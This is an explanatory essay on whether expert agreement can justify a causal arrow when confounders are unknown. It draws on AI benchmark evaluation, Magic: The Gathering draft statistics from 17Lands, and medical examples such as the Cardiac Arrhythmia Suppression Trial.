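# Can agreement that one thing affects another justify a causal arrow in AI evaluation when the confounders are unknown?

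## What do causal graphs, confounders and benchmark scores have to do with each other?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Organisations often compare scores before choosing a language model. For example, a buyer who needs a system to answer customers' letters might choose a model that scores 85% on a well-known benchmark over one that scores 78%. The buyer wants to know whether this choice will improve results in use, such as by increasing the number of letters answered correctly or reducing complaints.

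That is a question about cause and effect, because it concerns what would happen if the buyer did one thing instead of another. No list of scores, however long, contains the answer. Computer scientists, statisticians and epidemiologists have developed a notation for such questions. Its main tool is the causal graph, a diagram in which arrows stand for possible effects. Given the right graph, a researcher can often work out whether existing data will answer a causal question. Getting the right graph is harder. Expert agreement matters here because somebody has to decide which arrows to draw, usually without an experiment to settle it.

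### Arrows, confounders and colliders

The exposure is the supposed cause, and the outcome is the variable it might affect. When someone takes an aspirin for a headache, taking it is the exposure and the state of the headache an hour later is the outcome. For the buyer, the exposure is the choice of model. The outcome is a deployment outcome, meaning something that happens when the system does real work, such as tasks completed, errors made or harm done.

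A causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), represents variables as points joined by one-way arrows. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. An arrow from rain to wet pavement means that rain may affect the pavement directly, by a route that doesn't pass through other variables in the graph. Sources differ slightly on what an arrow means. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (Textor, 2015), the manual for a program that draws these graphs, treats an arrow as a claim that one variable might affect another. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) requires that whoever draws the arrow know of a direct effect on at least one individual. Under either definition, the arrow doesn't show the effect's size or whether it is positive or negative. Hernán and Robins give the example of a heart transplant that raises the risk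 of death in women and lowers it by the same amount in men. If women make up half the population, the average effect is zero, but the arrow from transplant to death is still correct.

A path is a chain of arrows between two variables that visits no variable twice. The arrows can point in either direction. Rain wets the pavement, people slip on the wet pavement, and some of them break their wrists, so a path runs from rain to broken wrists. It is a causal path because all its arrows point the same way. Other paths can make two variables associated even when neither affects the other.

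The most common reason for this is a confounder, a shared cause of the exposure and the outcome. In Hernán and Robins's example, people who carry a cigarette lighter get lung cancer more often than people who don't, although lighters don't cause cancer. Smoking causes cancer and also leads people to carry lighters. If a researcher looks only at non-smokers, the association disappears. Statisticians call this conditioning on smoking. Adjusting for smoking means making the comparison at every level of smoking and averaging the results. Smoking is an easy case because everybody has heard of it. An unknown confounder is one that nobody has thought of, which is worse than knowing about a confounder but lacking data on it.

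A collider is a common effect of two variables, and conditioning on it can create an association between them even when neither affects the other. *Covariates*, a page of online course notes, gives an example from Hollywood. Suppose that beauty and talent are unrelated in the general population, and that each helps an actor succeed. A successful actor who is not beautiful must then be talented, so beauty and talent are negatively related among successful actors. A researcher who adjusts for every available variable can create such associations by accident.

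Selection is the process that decides which cases end up in the data, and it often works through a collider. Hernán and Robins imagine an investigator who looks up at the sky in front of randomly chosen pedestrians to see whether they look up too. Afterwards she can use data only from those who consent. Shy people tend to refuse, and so do people who feel tricked because she looked up in front of them. Those who saw her look up and still consented are therefore less shy than the others who consented, and less shy people look up more anyway. Her data will show an association between her looking up and theirs even if she had no effect. Random assignment does not prevent this, because the selection happens after it.

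### Seeing and setting

Ordinary probability notation cannot express the difference between carrying a lighter and being made to carry one. $P(Y \mid A=a)$ is the probability of the outcome $Y$ among cases in which the exposure $A$ happened to have the value $a$. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced $P(Y \mid do(A=a))$ for the probability of $Y$ if somebody set $A$ to $a$ in every case. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, illustrate the difference with ice cream. Sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather raises both, so high sales are a reason to expect more crime. Setting sales to zero by shutting every shop would not change the crime rate. In the graph, setting a variable means deleting every arrow that points into it. The arrow from temperature to sales is deleted, for example, because temperature no longer affects sales once the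 shops are shut.

A randomised experiment deletes those arrows in reality: a coin toss decides who gets the exposure, and nothing else does. Without an experiment, a researcher has to get from seeing to setting by calculation, and the usual licence for doing so is the backdoor condition. A backdoor path is a path between exposure and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the exposure, like the one that runs from the lighter back to smoking and on to cancer. A set of variables $L$ satisfies the condition if it contains nothing that the exposure affects, directly or indirectly, and if conditioning on it blocks every backdoor path. In that case the adjustment formula holds:

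$$P(Y=y \mid do(A=a)) = \sum_{l} P(Y=y \mid A=a, L=l)\,P(L=l)$$

The formula takes the rate of the outcome among cases with exposure $a$ at each level of $L$, then averages these rates, weighting each level by its share of the whole population. The plain $P(Y \mid A=a)$ averages the same rates but weights each level by its share of the cases that had exposure $a$, and the confounding by $L$ lies entirely in this difference in weights.

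Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through an example with a drug and 700 patients. Among men, 93% of those who took the drug recovered, against 87% of those who did not. Among women, the figures were 73% and 69%, so the drug did better in both groups. Only 87 of the 350 people who took it were men, compared with 270 of the 350 who did not, and men recovered more often whether or not they took it. Pooling the sexes therefore gives a recovery rate of about 78% with the drug and 83% without, which makes the drug look harmful. Weighting the rates for men and women by their shares of all 700 patients reverses the result, giving 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without. This adjusted result is right if sex is the only confounder. If another confounder is missing from the graph, the formula will still return a number, and the error won't be visible in the arithmetic.

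*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the logs of a router, software that sends each query to one of several language models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model may have the worse average record simply because its queries were harder. Difficulty is the confounder here, as sex is in the drug example. Adjusting for it requires a decent measure of difficulty and some queries at every level of difficulty for both models, since nobody can average over cases that never occurred. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the other logged information are enough for the adjustment.

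### What exactly the buyer is asking

An estimand is the exact causal quantity that a study sets out to measure. "Is the first model better?" is too vague to be one. A usable version would be the difference in the share of next year's letters answered correctly if the first model handled all of them rather than the second:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(A=\text{first})) - P(Y=1 \mid do(A=\text{second}))$$

Buying one model rather than another is a much clearer action than raising a benchmark score, which a developer can do by making the model more able or by letting it memorise the answers. There is little reason to expect these two methods to have the same consequences for the buyer's letters, so "the effect of the score" on results in use has no single meaning until somebody specifies the method. Hernán and Robins discuss the same difficulty for weight loss and mortality. People can lose weight by eating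 less or by exercising more, and exercise also affects the risk of death in ways other than through weight.

Once the estimand is fixed, the next step is identification, which means showing that the assumptions and available data determine a single value for it. More data cannot fix a failure of identification. Frauen and colleagues consider a developer who judges a design change only by the scores a second language model gives to the answers. If this model favours long answers and no unbiased human scores exist, the change's real effect on users is not identified, and scoring another million answers would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

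### Benchmark scores as evidence

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), benchmarks, which are curated sets of questions and answers, are now the standard support for general statements about what a model can do, such as "this model can reason mathematically", and are more robust than an impression formed by asking the model a few questions. Popular benchmarks cover mathematics, science, common-sense puzzles and programming. Most are public, so outsiders can repeat the test.

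Benchmarks are meant to measure capability, which can't be observed directly. If capability affects both the score and the quality of real work, a high score is a reason to expect good work, just as carrying a lighter predicts lung cancer because smoking leads to both. How useful the score is to a buyer depends on what else affects it and how closely the tested ability matches the job. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, distinguishes reliability from validity. A reliable benchmark gives the same score when the test is repeated, but it can still leave out much of the ability it is meant to measure. Drawing conclusions about deployment from scores requires separate evidence of predictive and ecological validity. The survey also cites a finding that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material was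 easiest to get.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Public benchmarks are especially prone to it, because developers train language models on very large collections of web text that may include the questions. A model trained on the questions can answer some of them from memory, which raises its score without making it better at dealing with an angry customer. Training on the test task means using training material that resembles the benchmark's task but doesn't contain its questions. This can also raise a score, though some of what the model learns may carry over to real work. The buyer's seven-point gap could come from capability, contamination or a mixture, and nobody can tell which from the two scores alone.

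### Where the graph comes from

Many researchers hold that a causal graph has to come from knowledge of the field, because observational data by themselves fit too many graphs. Hernán and Robins point out that if two variables are associated, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, a third may cause both, or the data may include only cases selected on a common effect. Pearl (2009) argues more generally in *Causal inference in statistics* that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, Imbens (2020) expresses strong reservations about the usefulness of these graphs in economics. He considers coming up with the graph a major challenge and working out its consequences much easier. Researchers in causal discovery, who try to infer graphs from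 data, are more hopeful. They think that data can supply part of the graph under strong assumptions such as faithfulness. Faithfulness rules out effects that cancel exactly, so a researcher can infer from a statistical independence that an arrow is missing. Suppose three variables occur in the known order Z, A, Y and are all associated with one another, but Z and Y become independent once A is held fixed. Hernán and Robins show that, given faithfulness and unlimited data, A must affect Y, and A and Y have no hidden common cause. But a finite sample can only suggest that the independence is exact, and Pearl counts faithfulness itself as a causal assumption.

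For questions about AI models in use, then, at least some arrows will have to come from what people in the field already believe. In *Embarrassingly Causal*, the statistician Ramos (2026) notes that many sources tell researchers to justify an arrow by expert knowledge, but that there is no guidance on how much is enough. Ramos proposes that an arrow is defensible when practically everyone in the field accepts it. Is that much agreement enough to draw an arrow, and would less be enough?

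## What is the "embarrassingly causal" criterion, and how is it argued for?

Ramos calls a relation between exposure and outcome "embarrassingly causal" when knowledge of the field supports it so strongly that its arrow in a causal graph is uncontroversial. The definition covers only that arrow, so the rest of the graph may still be wrong, and there may be confounders that nobody has thought of. Ramos considers it "somewhat meaningless" to ask how many specialists must endorse an arrow for it to meet the definition, but sees some truth in the idea, since an arrow that practically everyone accepts is defensible.

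Ramos wants researchers to settle this before they collect any data, on the grounds that causal assumptions determine whether a dataset has any bearing on a causal question. Epidemiologists often apply Austin Bradford Hill's 1965 list of considerations later, to judge whether an association they have already found is causal.

### A booster draft as a causal question

Ramos's main example is *Magic: The Gathering*, a collectible card game. In a booster draft, eight players each open a pack of 15 cards, take one and pass the rest to a neighbour until the cards run out. They repeat this with a second and a third pack, changing direction each time. Each player ends up with 45 cards and builds a deck of at least 40. About 17 of the 40 are usually basic lands, which supply the mana to play the other cards and which players add after the draft, so only about half of the 45 picks get into the deck.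 On *Magic Arena*, the online version, players then face opponents from a general queue, who need not have been in the same draft. The numbers vary a little. *Predicting Drafted Deck Strength for "Magic: the Gathering"* (Rigaux and Kashima, 2026) describes packs of 13 to 15 cards, which make 39 to 45 picks, and decks that stay in play until they have won seven games or lost three.

Write $C_t$ for the card a player takes at pick $t$, and let $W=1$ if the player wins some later match with the finished deck. Ramos's first estimand is the probability of winning if the player takes card $c$ at that pick, and the second is the difference between taking $c$ and taking another card $c'$ from the same pack:

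$$P(W=1 \mid do(C_t=c))$$

$$P(W=1 \mid do(C_t=c)) - P(W=1 \mid do(C_t=c'))$$

A pick's effect includes everything that follows from it. Someone who opens with a powerful red card will probably take more red cards afterwards, and if this leads to a better deck, the improvement is partly an effect of the first pick. A player who knew these quantities would have a clear strategy for the first pick, such as taking the card with the largest advantage among those that reach some minimum chance of winning. Later picks also depend on the cards already taken. The quantities are hard to estimate because the result of a match depends on both players' skill, every other card in both decks and a good deal of luck.

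### What the 17Lands statistics measure

17Lands is a website that collects records from *Arena* players who install its tracker. For each draft, it logs the packs the player saw, the cards taken, the deck and the results. Ward (2026), in *DraftFM*, assembled almost 170 million picks from the site's public files on 32 card sets. But these records are observational, since nobody assigned the picks at random.

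The site uses these records to calculate statistics for each card. Games in Hand Win Rate is the share of games won among those in which the player drew the card, in the opening hand or later. Improvement in Hand, which other writers call improvement when drawn, is that rate minus the win rate in games where the card was in the deck but the player never saw it. Macready's *Best and Worst Cards to Draft in ONE According to Data* gives the example of Bladehold War-Whip. Players with it in their decks won 62.6% of the games in which they drew it and 56.2% of those in which they didn't, an improvement of 6.4 percentage points.

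These look like estimates of the two quantities a drafter wants, but Ramos shows that they are closer to something else. If $D_c=1$ means that the player draws card $c$, the nearest estimands are

$$P(W=1 \mid do(C_t=c), D_c=1)$$

for Games in Hand Win Rate and

$$P(W=1 \mid do(C_t=c), D_c=1) - P(W=1 \mid do(C_t=c), D_c=0)$$

for Improvement in Hand. Both condition on drawing the card, which happens after the pick and which the drafter can't choose. The second expression also has no $c'$ in it. It compares games in which the card turned up with games in which it stayed in the deck, whereas the drafter wants to compare it with the other cards in the pack.

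For example, Macready reports that Atraxa, Grand Unifier had the largest Improvement in Hand of any card in its set, with a win rate of 62.0% when drawn and 43.3% when not. Atraxa needs four colours of mana, the resource that lands produce, and Macready thinks that most four-colour decks in that set existed only to play it. Such a deck does well when the player draws Atraxa and badly otherwise. If the player draws it in two games out of five, the deck wins about 51% overall, which is below the 55% or so that Rigaux and Kashima give as typical of 17Lands players. Atraxa may therefore have been a poor first pick despite its high Improvement in Hand.

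A drafter may also pick a card and never play it. ChannelFireball's *Top 10 Over and Underrated MTG Commons in Dominaria United Limited* notes that players leave many of the Shield-Wall Sentinels they pick out of their decks, and that those who do play the card have great decks. The card's win rate omits the drafts in which the pick was wasted, but a drafter deciding whether to take it has to consider that risk.

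The statistics are biased even as estimates of the two quantities that condition on drawing the card. One reason is that players see more of their cards in longer games. Suppose a deck plays equal numbers of short and long games, and wins 70% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones. Its player sees 12 of the 40 cards in a short game and 18 in a long one. Suppose also that one of the cards has no effect on who wins. The player draws it in 30% of short games and 45% of long games, so the games in which it appears are disproportionately long. The deck wins 52% of those games and about 57% of the rest, so the card's Improvement in Hand is almost minus 5 points even though it has no effect. In a deck that did better in long games, the same card would get a positive figure.

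Adjusting for game length wouldn't solve the problem. A strong card can end a game early, so length is partly an effect of the card, and the backdoor condition rules out adjusting for anything the exposure affects. The win rate when the card is in the opening hand, which 17Lands also publishes, might be a better measure. In *Using 17Lands.com As A Resource To Improve At Limited*, the former professional player Sam Black points out that this measure gives every card an equal chance of appearing however long the game lasts, though it favours cards that are best in the first few turns. The shuffle randomises which cards a player draws, much as a coin toss assigns treatments in an experiment. However, it draws from a finished deck, and the drafter wants to know which card to put in the deck.

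Deck quality can also distort a card's win rate. Black's example is Axgard Armory, which had the eleventh-highest win rate in its set across all games played by decks containing it. Yet those decks won more often when the player did not draw it. Black attributes this to people playing it mainly in red-white decks, which were strong anyway, and probably in the ones with good equipment cards for it to find. Players could also get it late in the draft, so they had spent their early picks on something better. For a later pick like this one, the cards already taken are a confounder, because they influence both the choice of card and the chance of winning. The overall ranking can reverse within one type of deck, as the drug's results did when Pearl, Glymour and Jewell separated men from women. Zhu (2023), in *The use of data in Magic*, quotes an example from the 17Lands analyst Sierkovitz in which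 one card wins 57% overall and another wins 55%, but in one particular deck they win 54% and 58% respectively.

Skill is a confounder from the first pick, since good players choose different cards and also play better. MTG Arena Zone's *How to Improve Your MTG Draft Skills Using Data* compares the site's top tier of players, who win around 60% of their games, with its bottom tier, who win around 48%. In the set it examines, the bottom tier picked Seraph of New Capenna twice as often as the top tier, so some of that card's low win rate must come from the people who played it.

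Finally, the data comes only from players who chose to install the 17Lands tracker. Every game has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate over all players must be 50%. Among 17Lands players it is about 55%, which Rigaux and Kashima attribute to self-selection. *UrzaGPT* (Bertram, 2025) likewise notes that players who install the tracker tend to be proficient and invested in the game. A card with a 54% win rate may therefore be slightly below average, and a card that experts win with may do less for a beginner who misplays it.

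### Do the statistics help players win?

Ramos knows about most of these biases and builds the argument on them. No reasonable drafter doubts that picks affect wins. The rules of the game almost guarantee it, because players build their decks from the cards they picked and can only play cards from those decks. Ramos adds that players have used the 17Lands statistics "widely and effectively" to choose cards, as though the numbers were causal estimates. Ramos concludes from this that seriously confounded data can still inform decisions when the causal relation itself is beyond dispute.

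The evidence that players use the statistics effectively is testimony from three experts. Alex Nikolic, who makes videos about drafting, calls Games in Hand Win Rate "the gold standard" for a card's raw power but considers Improvement in Hand unreliable. Black takes a negative Improvement in Hand as a sign that drawing the card hurts. Sierkovitz warns that raw win rates can't separate the card's effect from the rest of the deck's, but still recommends the data as a "humble servant". All three understand the biases and use the numbers anyway, which is some evidence that the numbers are useful. None of the statements Ramos quotes includes a measurement of how much anyone's win rate rose.

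Black's article does describe data changing an expert's mind. Almost everyone who wrote about the set, including Black, had ranked Behold the Multiverse among its best cards. The 17Lands figures put another blue card, Run Ashore, ahead of it in nearly every category. Black came to agree, and after 130 drafts found that the site's ranking of the green commons also matched experience. But Black had been checking the figures throughout those drafts, so the experience is not an independent test of them.

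There is little data on whether consulting the statistics raises win rates. The closest evidence is MTG Arena Zone's finding that bottom-tier players took cards from the weaker half of the set about three percentage points more often than top-tier players did. The article estimates that this could mean six to eight more mediocre cards over a whole draft. That fits the idea that beginners would gain by avoiding such cards. But "weaker" here means having a low win rate on 17Lands, so the comparison assumes the statistic is useful. It also doesn't separate players who looked at the statistics from players who didn't.

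Rigaux and Kashima ran a more precise test. For each draft, they took the 23 best cards the player had picked, averaged the win rates of decks containing those cards, and used the average to predict how well the new deck would do. In two weeks of data from one set, the rank correlation between prediction and result was about 0.14. They estimate that even a deck's true win rate would correlate at only about 0.23 with its results, because a deck plays so few games. The card statistics therefore contain a fair amount of information about which decks will win. This may be partly because good players take those cards and also play well, in which case a weak player who copied the picks would gain less than the correlation suggests. Ward makes a similar distinction for DraftFM, a model that predicts which card a human drafter will take. Its agreement with human picks doesn't show that the picks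 were right, and Ward left the comparison with real results to a later note.

Zhu, however, refers to three cases, identified by people who write and make videos about the game, in which simply following the data lowered a player's chance of winning. TopDeck.gg's *How to Draft a Deck* favors using 17Lands for early picks but reports that relying on it more heavily usually does more harm than good, because it distracts from the plan for the deck. This partly agrees with Ramos's experts, who also recommend the numbers mainly for early picks. A proper test would show the statistics to a random half of a group of drafters and compare the two halves' win rates. Ramos cites no such experiment, and neither MTG Arena Zone nor Rigaux and Kashima ran one. The statistics probably help someone who knows little about a new set, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

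### What the criterion permits

Ramos's formal claim is only that if a relation is embarrassingly causal, that is sufficient reason to draw the arrow, define an estimand and collect observational data to try to estimate it. As with any arrow, the sign and size of the effect stay open, and Ramos allows that the effect may be exactly zero. Identification may be difficult or impossible. Ramos says that researchers must still provide a valid way of estimating the effect, and that the criterion does not excuse less rigorous methods.

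Ramos goes further in some passages, writing that the quality gives confidence that purely associational data "are causally informative", whatever their values turn out to be, and that taking the card with the highest Games in Hand Win Rate at the first pick is a valid, causally informed decision. Agreement that the arrow exists can't support this, because it doesn't show whether a biased statistic can improve choices. Drafters would be just as sure that picks affect wins if 17Lands published its table with the rankings reversed, and following that table would make them lose. Using the real table is justified by other knowledge, for example that shuffling makes the draw partly random and that experienced players can recognise a card that wins mainly because its deck is strong.

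The arrow alone also doesn't justify collecting data. It makes the data relevant, but Ramos accepts that the effect may not be identifiable from them, in which case collecting them may be a waste of money. The universal agreement among drafters directly supports only the claim that the arrow belongs in the graph, not the further claims that the data are worth having and that a number calculated from them measures the effect.

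Ramos accepts that researchers may analyse observational data without this quality, and may use explicitly causal methods such as instrumental variables, which are sources of variation in the exposure that stand in for random assignment. But Ramos thinks that when the quality is absent, other causal structures are at least as plausible, such as unmeasured confounding or an effect of the supposed outcome on the exposure. Any estimate then depends on a causal graph that knowledge of the field does not single out. Ramos is especially sceptical of causal discovery for this reason.

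This treats cases short of near-universal agreement too much alike. If four-fifths of a field accept an arrow, the relation isn't embarrassingly causal, but the rival explanations aren't necessarily equally plausible. Unmeasured confounding also isn't really a rival to the arrow, since both can be present at once. In the draft, picks certainly affect wins and skill certainly distorts the win rates.

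### Medical examples and advice to researchers

Ramos gives several examples from medicine. When a randomised trial has convinced people that a treatment works, a later study of that treatment in ordinary practice starts with a causal arrow that few would contest. The trial's result strictly applies only to the population its participants represent, but Ramos argues that the effect can plausibly carry over to other populations, and that this is enough to justify gathering data on them. In support, Ramos mentions US Food and Drug Administration guidance on using real-world data to help approve new uses for drugs already on the market. The guidance is an awkward fit because a new use may mean a different disease. A trial showing that a drug prevents strokes is good evidence for an arrow from the drug to strokes, but an arrow from the drug to dementia would need its own evidence.

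Other relations have a mechanism that everyone accepts. Ramos lists radiation and cancer, asbestos and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs), and alcohol and cirrhosis of the liver. The radiation example includes INWORKS, a study of workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States that estimated the effect of low doses on deaths from cancer. Radiation was already known to cause cancer, and the study's purpose was to find out how much risk a given dose adds. Ramos says agreement leaves this kind of question open.

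The paper ends by advising that authors can justify an arrow by showing that it is embarrassingly causal, for instance by citing a convincing trial. Reviewers should check whether specialists really see the relation that way. If they don't, the authors should set out the competing arguments fairly. Reviewers who are specialists themselves should explain any doubts they have, however large or statistically significant the estimated effect is. Readers should be cautious when an arrow isn't embarrassingly causal, because a large effect can't by itself rule out an explanation involving an unobserved variable.

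Ramos doesn't say whether "practically everyone" means 95% of specialists or 99.9%, how to poll them, or who belongs to the field. This hardly matters in the draft, because it would be difficult to find a single player who thinks picks have no effect on results. But for a less obvious relation, two conscientious reviewers could apply the criterion to the same arrow and reach opposite conclusions, and Ramos gives an editor no rule for deciding between them.

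## Does drawing an arrow need expert agreement, and what can agreement establish?

Drawing an arrow in a causal graph is usually taken to commit a researcher to very little, so expert agreement may matter more for the arrows left out. *Causal Diagrams* (Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto, 2020) advises epidemiologists to draw an arrow if they suspect a direct effect on at least one individual in the population, or even if they are just unwilling to rule one out. Leaving the arrow out assumes that the first variable has no direct effect on the second for anybody, which is why Textor calls omission the stronger claim.

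### Present and missing arrows

The equations behind a graph make the difference clear. In Textor's account, each variable is a function of the variables with arrows into it and a random residual. If the only arrow into the outcome $Y$ comes from the exposure $A$, the equation is

$$Y = f(A, \varepsilon_Y)$$

Here $\varepsilon_Y$ stands for everything else that influences $Y$, and $f$ can be any function, including one that ignores $A$. Without the arrow, the equation is $Y = f(\varepsilon_Y)$. Any process that fits this equation also fits the one with the arrow, so adding the arrow can't make a correct graph wrong, as long as it doesn't create a loop.

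The demanding assumption is that $\varepsilon_Y$ is statistically independent of $A$. A common cause of $A$ and $Y$ that is missing from the graph would be part of $\varepsilon_Y$ and would also influence $A$, so $\varepsilon_Y$ and $A$ would normally be associated. Textor's simplest example has two variables, smoking and lung cancer, and one arrow. Because the graph contains nothing else, it also implies that no other variable directly influences both. Hernán and Robins likewise require the graph to include every common cause of any two variables in it, even if nobody has measured that cause.

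Hernán and Robins set a stricter condition for drawing an arrow: the researcher must know that the exposure affects at least one individual. Agreement among specialists could help to meet it. One affected individual is enough, but to leave the arrow out, a researcher must know that there is no direct effect on anyone. Ramos allows the effect of an embarrassingly causal exposure to be exactly zero. If this means that benefits to some people may cancel harms to others, the arrow still meets Hernán and Robins's definition. If it means that the exposure may affect nobody, the arrow has only Textor's weaker meaning, and drawing it requires no consensus. Either way, a study that sets out to estimate the effect of $A$ on $Y$ has to include the arrow, because leaving it out would assume that the effect is zero.

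In *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders in applied health*, Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020) recommend that researchers generally assume an arrow between any two variables, and ideally justify each omission with theory or evidence. They reviewed 234 health research articles that reported using causal graphs, of which 144 made at least one graph available. The median number of variables was 12 and the median number of arrows was 29. A graph with 12 variables has room for 66 arrows, so one with 29 omits 37, and each omission assumes exactly no direct effect. Eight of the 144 articles cited evidence for arrows they had drawn, which Tennant and colleagues consider arguably unnecessary. None reported checking whether the graph was compatible with the data, although this can sometimes reveal a missing arrow.

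However, drawing everything can make the effect impossible to estimate. Suppose a cautious researcher adds an unmeasured common cause of the exposure and the outcome. The adjustment formula needs data on that variable, so it can't be applied, and without some further assumption the effect is not identified. To get an estimate, the researcher has to leave something out, and deciding what to leave out is what really requires knowledge of the field. In *Assessing Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices towards Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Barnard-Mayers, Childs and colleagues surveyed epidemiologists and medical researchers in 2019, mainly through Twitter, and received about 400 responses. Only half of the respondents knew that omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one. The difficulty they most often reported in building a graph was choosing which arrows to omit.

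### An agreed effect and an unknown confounder

The main objection to Ramos's criterion follows from this older literature. The criterion justifies the weakest claim in the graph and gives no support to the strongest, which is that no common cause is missing. Let $U$ be a confounder that nobody has thought of. The true equations might be

$$A = g(U, \varepsilon_A), \qquad Y = f(A, U, \varepsilon_Y)$$

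Everyone who thinks that $A$ affects $Y$ is then right, but the association between $A$ and $Y$ probably differs from the effect. Specialists could all agree that $A$ belongs in the second equation without having considered whether $U$ belongs in both.

Ramos's view that unmeasured confounding is a rival explanation when agreement is lacking is partly right if the question is what explains an association already found. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that $A$ affects $Y$ and, independently, a 50% chance that an unknown variable affects both. Suppose also that $A$ and $Y$ will be associated if either is true. Finding an association raises the chance of an unknown confounder from 50% to 67%, because it rules out the one case in four in which neither is true. If it then becomes certain that $A$ affects $Y$, a confounder is no longer needed to explain the association, and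 the chance of one falls back to 50%, where it was before anyone looked at the data. Certainty about the arrow therefore removes only the suspicion that the association added, and leaves a 50% chance that a confounder biases the estimate.

Serious confounding may even tend to accompany accepted effects, because people who think something matters choose it carefully, for reasons connected with the outcome. In Hernán and Robins's main example, the severity of a patient's heart disease influences both whether the patient gets a transplant and whether the patient dies. Doctors consider severity because they believe that transplants affect survival. Good drafters choose their cards carefully because they know that picks affect wins, which is why skill distorts the 17Lands figures. If everybody considered an exposure irrelevant, it would be more likely to reach people haphazardly.

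### Listing what a graph leaves out

*DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)* (Haber, Wood and colleagues, 2020) offers a systematic way to find the hidden assumptions in a causal graph. The user starts with a graph that contains only the exposure, the outcome and the variables that the analysis adjusts for. For each pair of variables, an algorithm tries adding an arrow in either direction and adding an unknown common cause. It also tries reversing each existing arrow, along with neighbouring arrows if necessary. The algorithm lists an altered graph if it has no loops and changes either the variables that need adjustment or the number of causal paths from exposure to outcome. The researcher then has to argue that each listed alternative is impossible or negligible.

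In one example, an analysis adjusts for a single confounder and leaves out another that the researchers know about. The list has five entries:

- the known confounder that the analysis leaves out;
- an unknown confounder;
- an effect of the outcome on the exposure;
- the possibility that the variable adjusted for is really a mediator, meaning that the exposure affects it and it affects the outcome;
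- the possibility that this variable is really a collider.

The same list applies to the fifth pick of a booster draft if an analyst adjusts for the player's skill but not for the four cards already taken. The matches come after the draft, so winning them can't have affected the pick. One pick is also very unlikely to change the player's skill, which rules out the mediator and the collider and leaves the two confounders. Universal agreement that picks affect wins helps rule out at most one of the five entries, the reversed arrow, which the order of events already rules out.

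Haber and colleagues describe the method as a shift in the burden of proof, since the user begins by presuming that the model is invalid. The method can't identify the correct graph. Its entry for an unknown confounder stands for a potentially infinite number of mechanisms, so nobody can examine each one. Researchers can sometimes address unknown confounding through study design or by calculating how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the result, but agreement about the main arrow doesn't help with either. The published algorithm also leaves out selection and measurement error, although Haber and colleagues expect that others could add them. Anyone using it to check a study of benchmark scores would have to add selection themselves.

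### Relevance and direction

Ramos's criterion is best defended as a modest preliminary check. Researchers can use it to judge whether a dataset is relevant to their question and which way the effect runs, and it discourages studies of implausible causes. In the made-up example, if the chance that $A$ affects $Y$ is only 1% and the chance of an unknown confounder is still 50%, finding an association raises the chance of a confounder to 99% but the chance that $A$ affects $Y$ only to about 2%. A study like this would mostly produce false alarms. When everybody already accepts that there is an effect, the researcher can concentrate on how large it is and what is distorting the estimate.

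This is a good reason to choose one study over another, but it doesn't make agreement a condition for drawing the arrow. A researcher could accept the whole defence and still draw arrows by default.

Expert agreement is more useful for deciding which way an arrow should point. Even someone who draws every possible arrow has to choose each one's direction, and data collected at one time may not show the order of events. *Urinary tract infections in children*, which describes a diagnostic model that specialists helped to build, reports that many of the relationships were "fairly intuitive and not controversial" because they linked clear, often visible events in an obvious order. The team therefore relied on moderated discussion and didn't run a full Delphi process, in which experts usually answer several rounds of questionnaires anonymously. This kind of agreement is valuable because the specialists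 can see what they are agreeing about, which they can't do with an unknown confounder.

Ramos's advice to reviewers would also improve on current practice. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. For 50 of them, the authors didn't indicate what evidence supported the arrows, and for another 11 they mentioned evidence without citing it. They reported using expert knowledge for only 11 of the 72. Deng and Du regard this as a failure to justify the arrows, whereas Tennant and colleagues would be more worried about the arrows that aren't there. A reviewer could address both concerns by asking whether specialists accept the main arrow, and then whether they accept that nothing else affects both of the variables it connects. Outside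 randomised experiments, few studies will get a yes to the second question from practically everyone.

A good answer to the reviewer wouldn't guarantee a good analysis. Deng and Du also found that for 39 of the 72 graphs, the researchers adjusted for different variables than the graph required, often because data were missing.

### An effect with the wrong sign

Specialists can agree that two variables are connected without agreeing on which affects the other. Even if they agree on the direction, they can disagree about whether the effect is positive or negative, or how large it is. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), which proposes a way to build graphs from experts' answers, treats connection and direction separately. It uses one probability for whether the expert reports an arrow between two variables and another for which way the expert points it. Each has its own parameter for how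 well the expert can distinguish the possibilities, so an expert can be reliable about connections but poor at directions. Neither probability covers the effect's sign or size. The method also assumes there are no hidden common causes, so even a perfectly reliable expert would not answer the main objection, that an unknown confounder could explain the connection.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how much can depend on the sign of an effect. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, and the trial tested whether this would save lives.

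According to *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first looked for a drug and dose that suppressed the extra heartbeats in each of 2,309 patients. They succeeded in 1,727, who were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about 46 extra deaths per thousand patients treated, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, as summarised by Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on either drug had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

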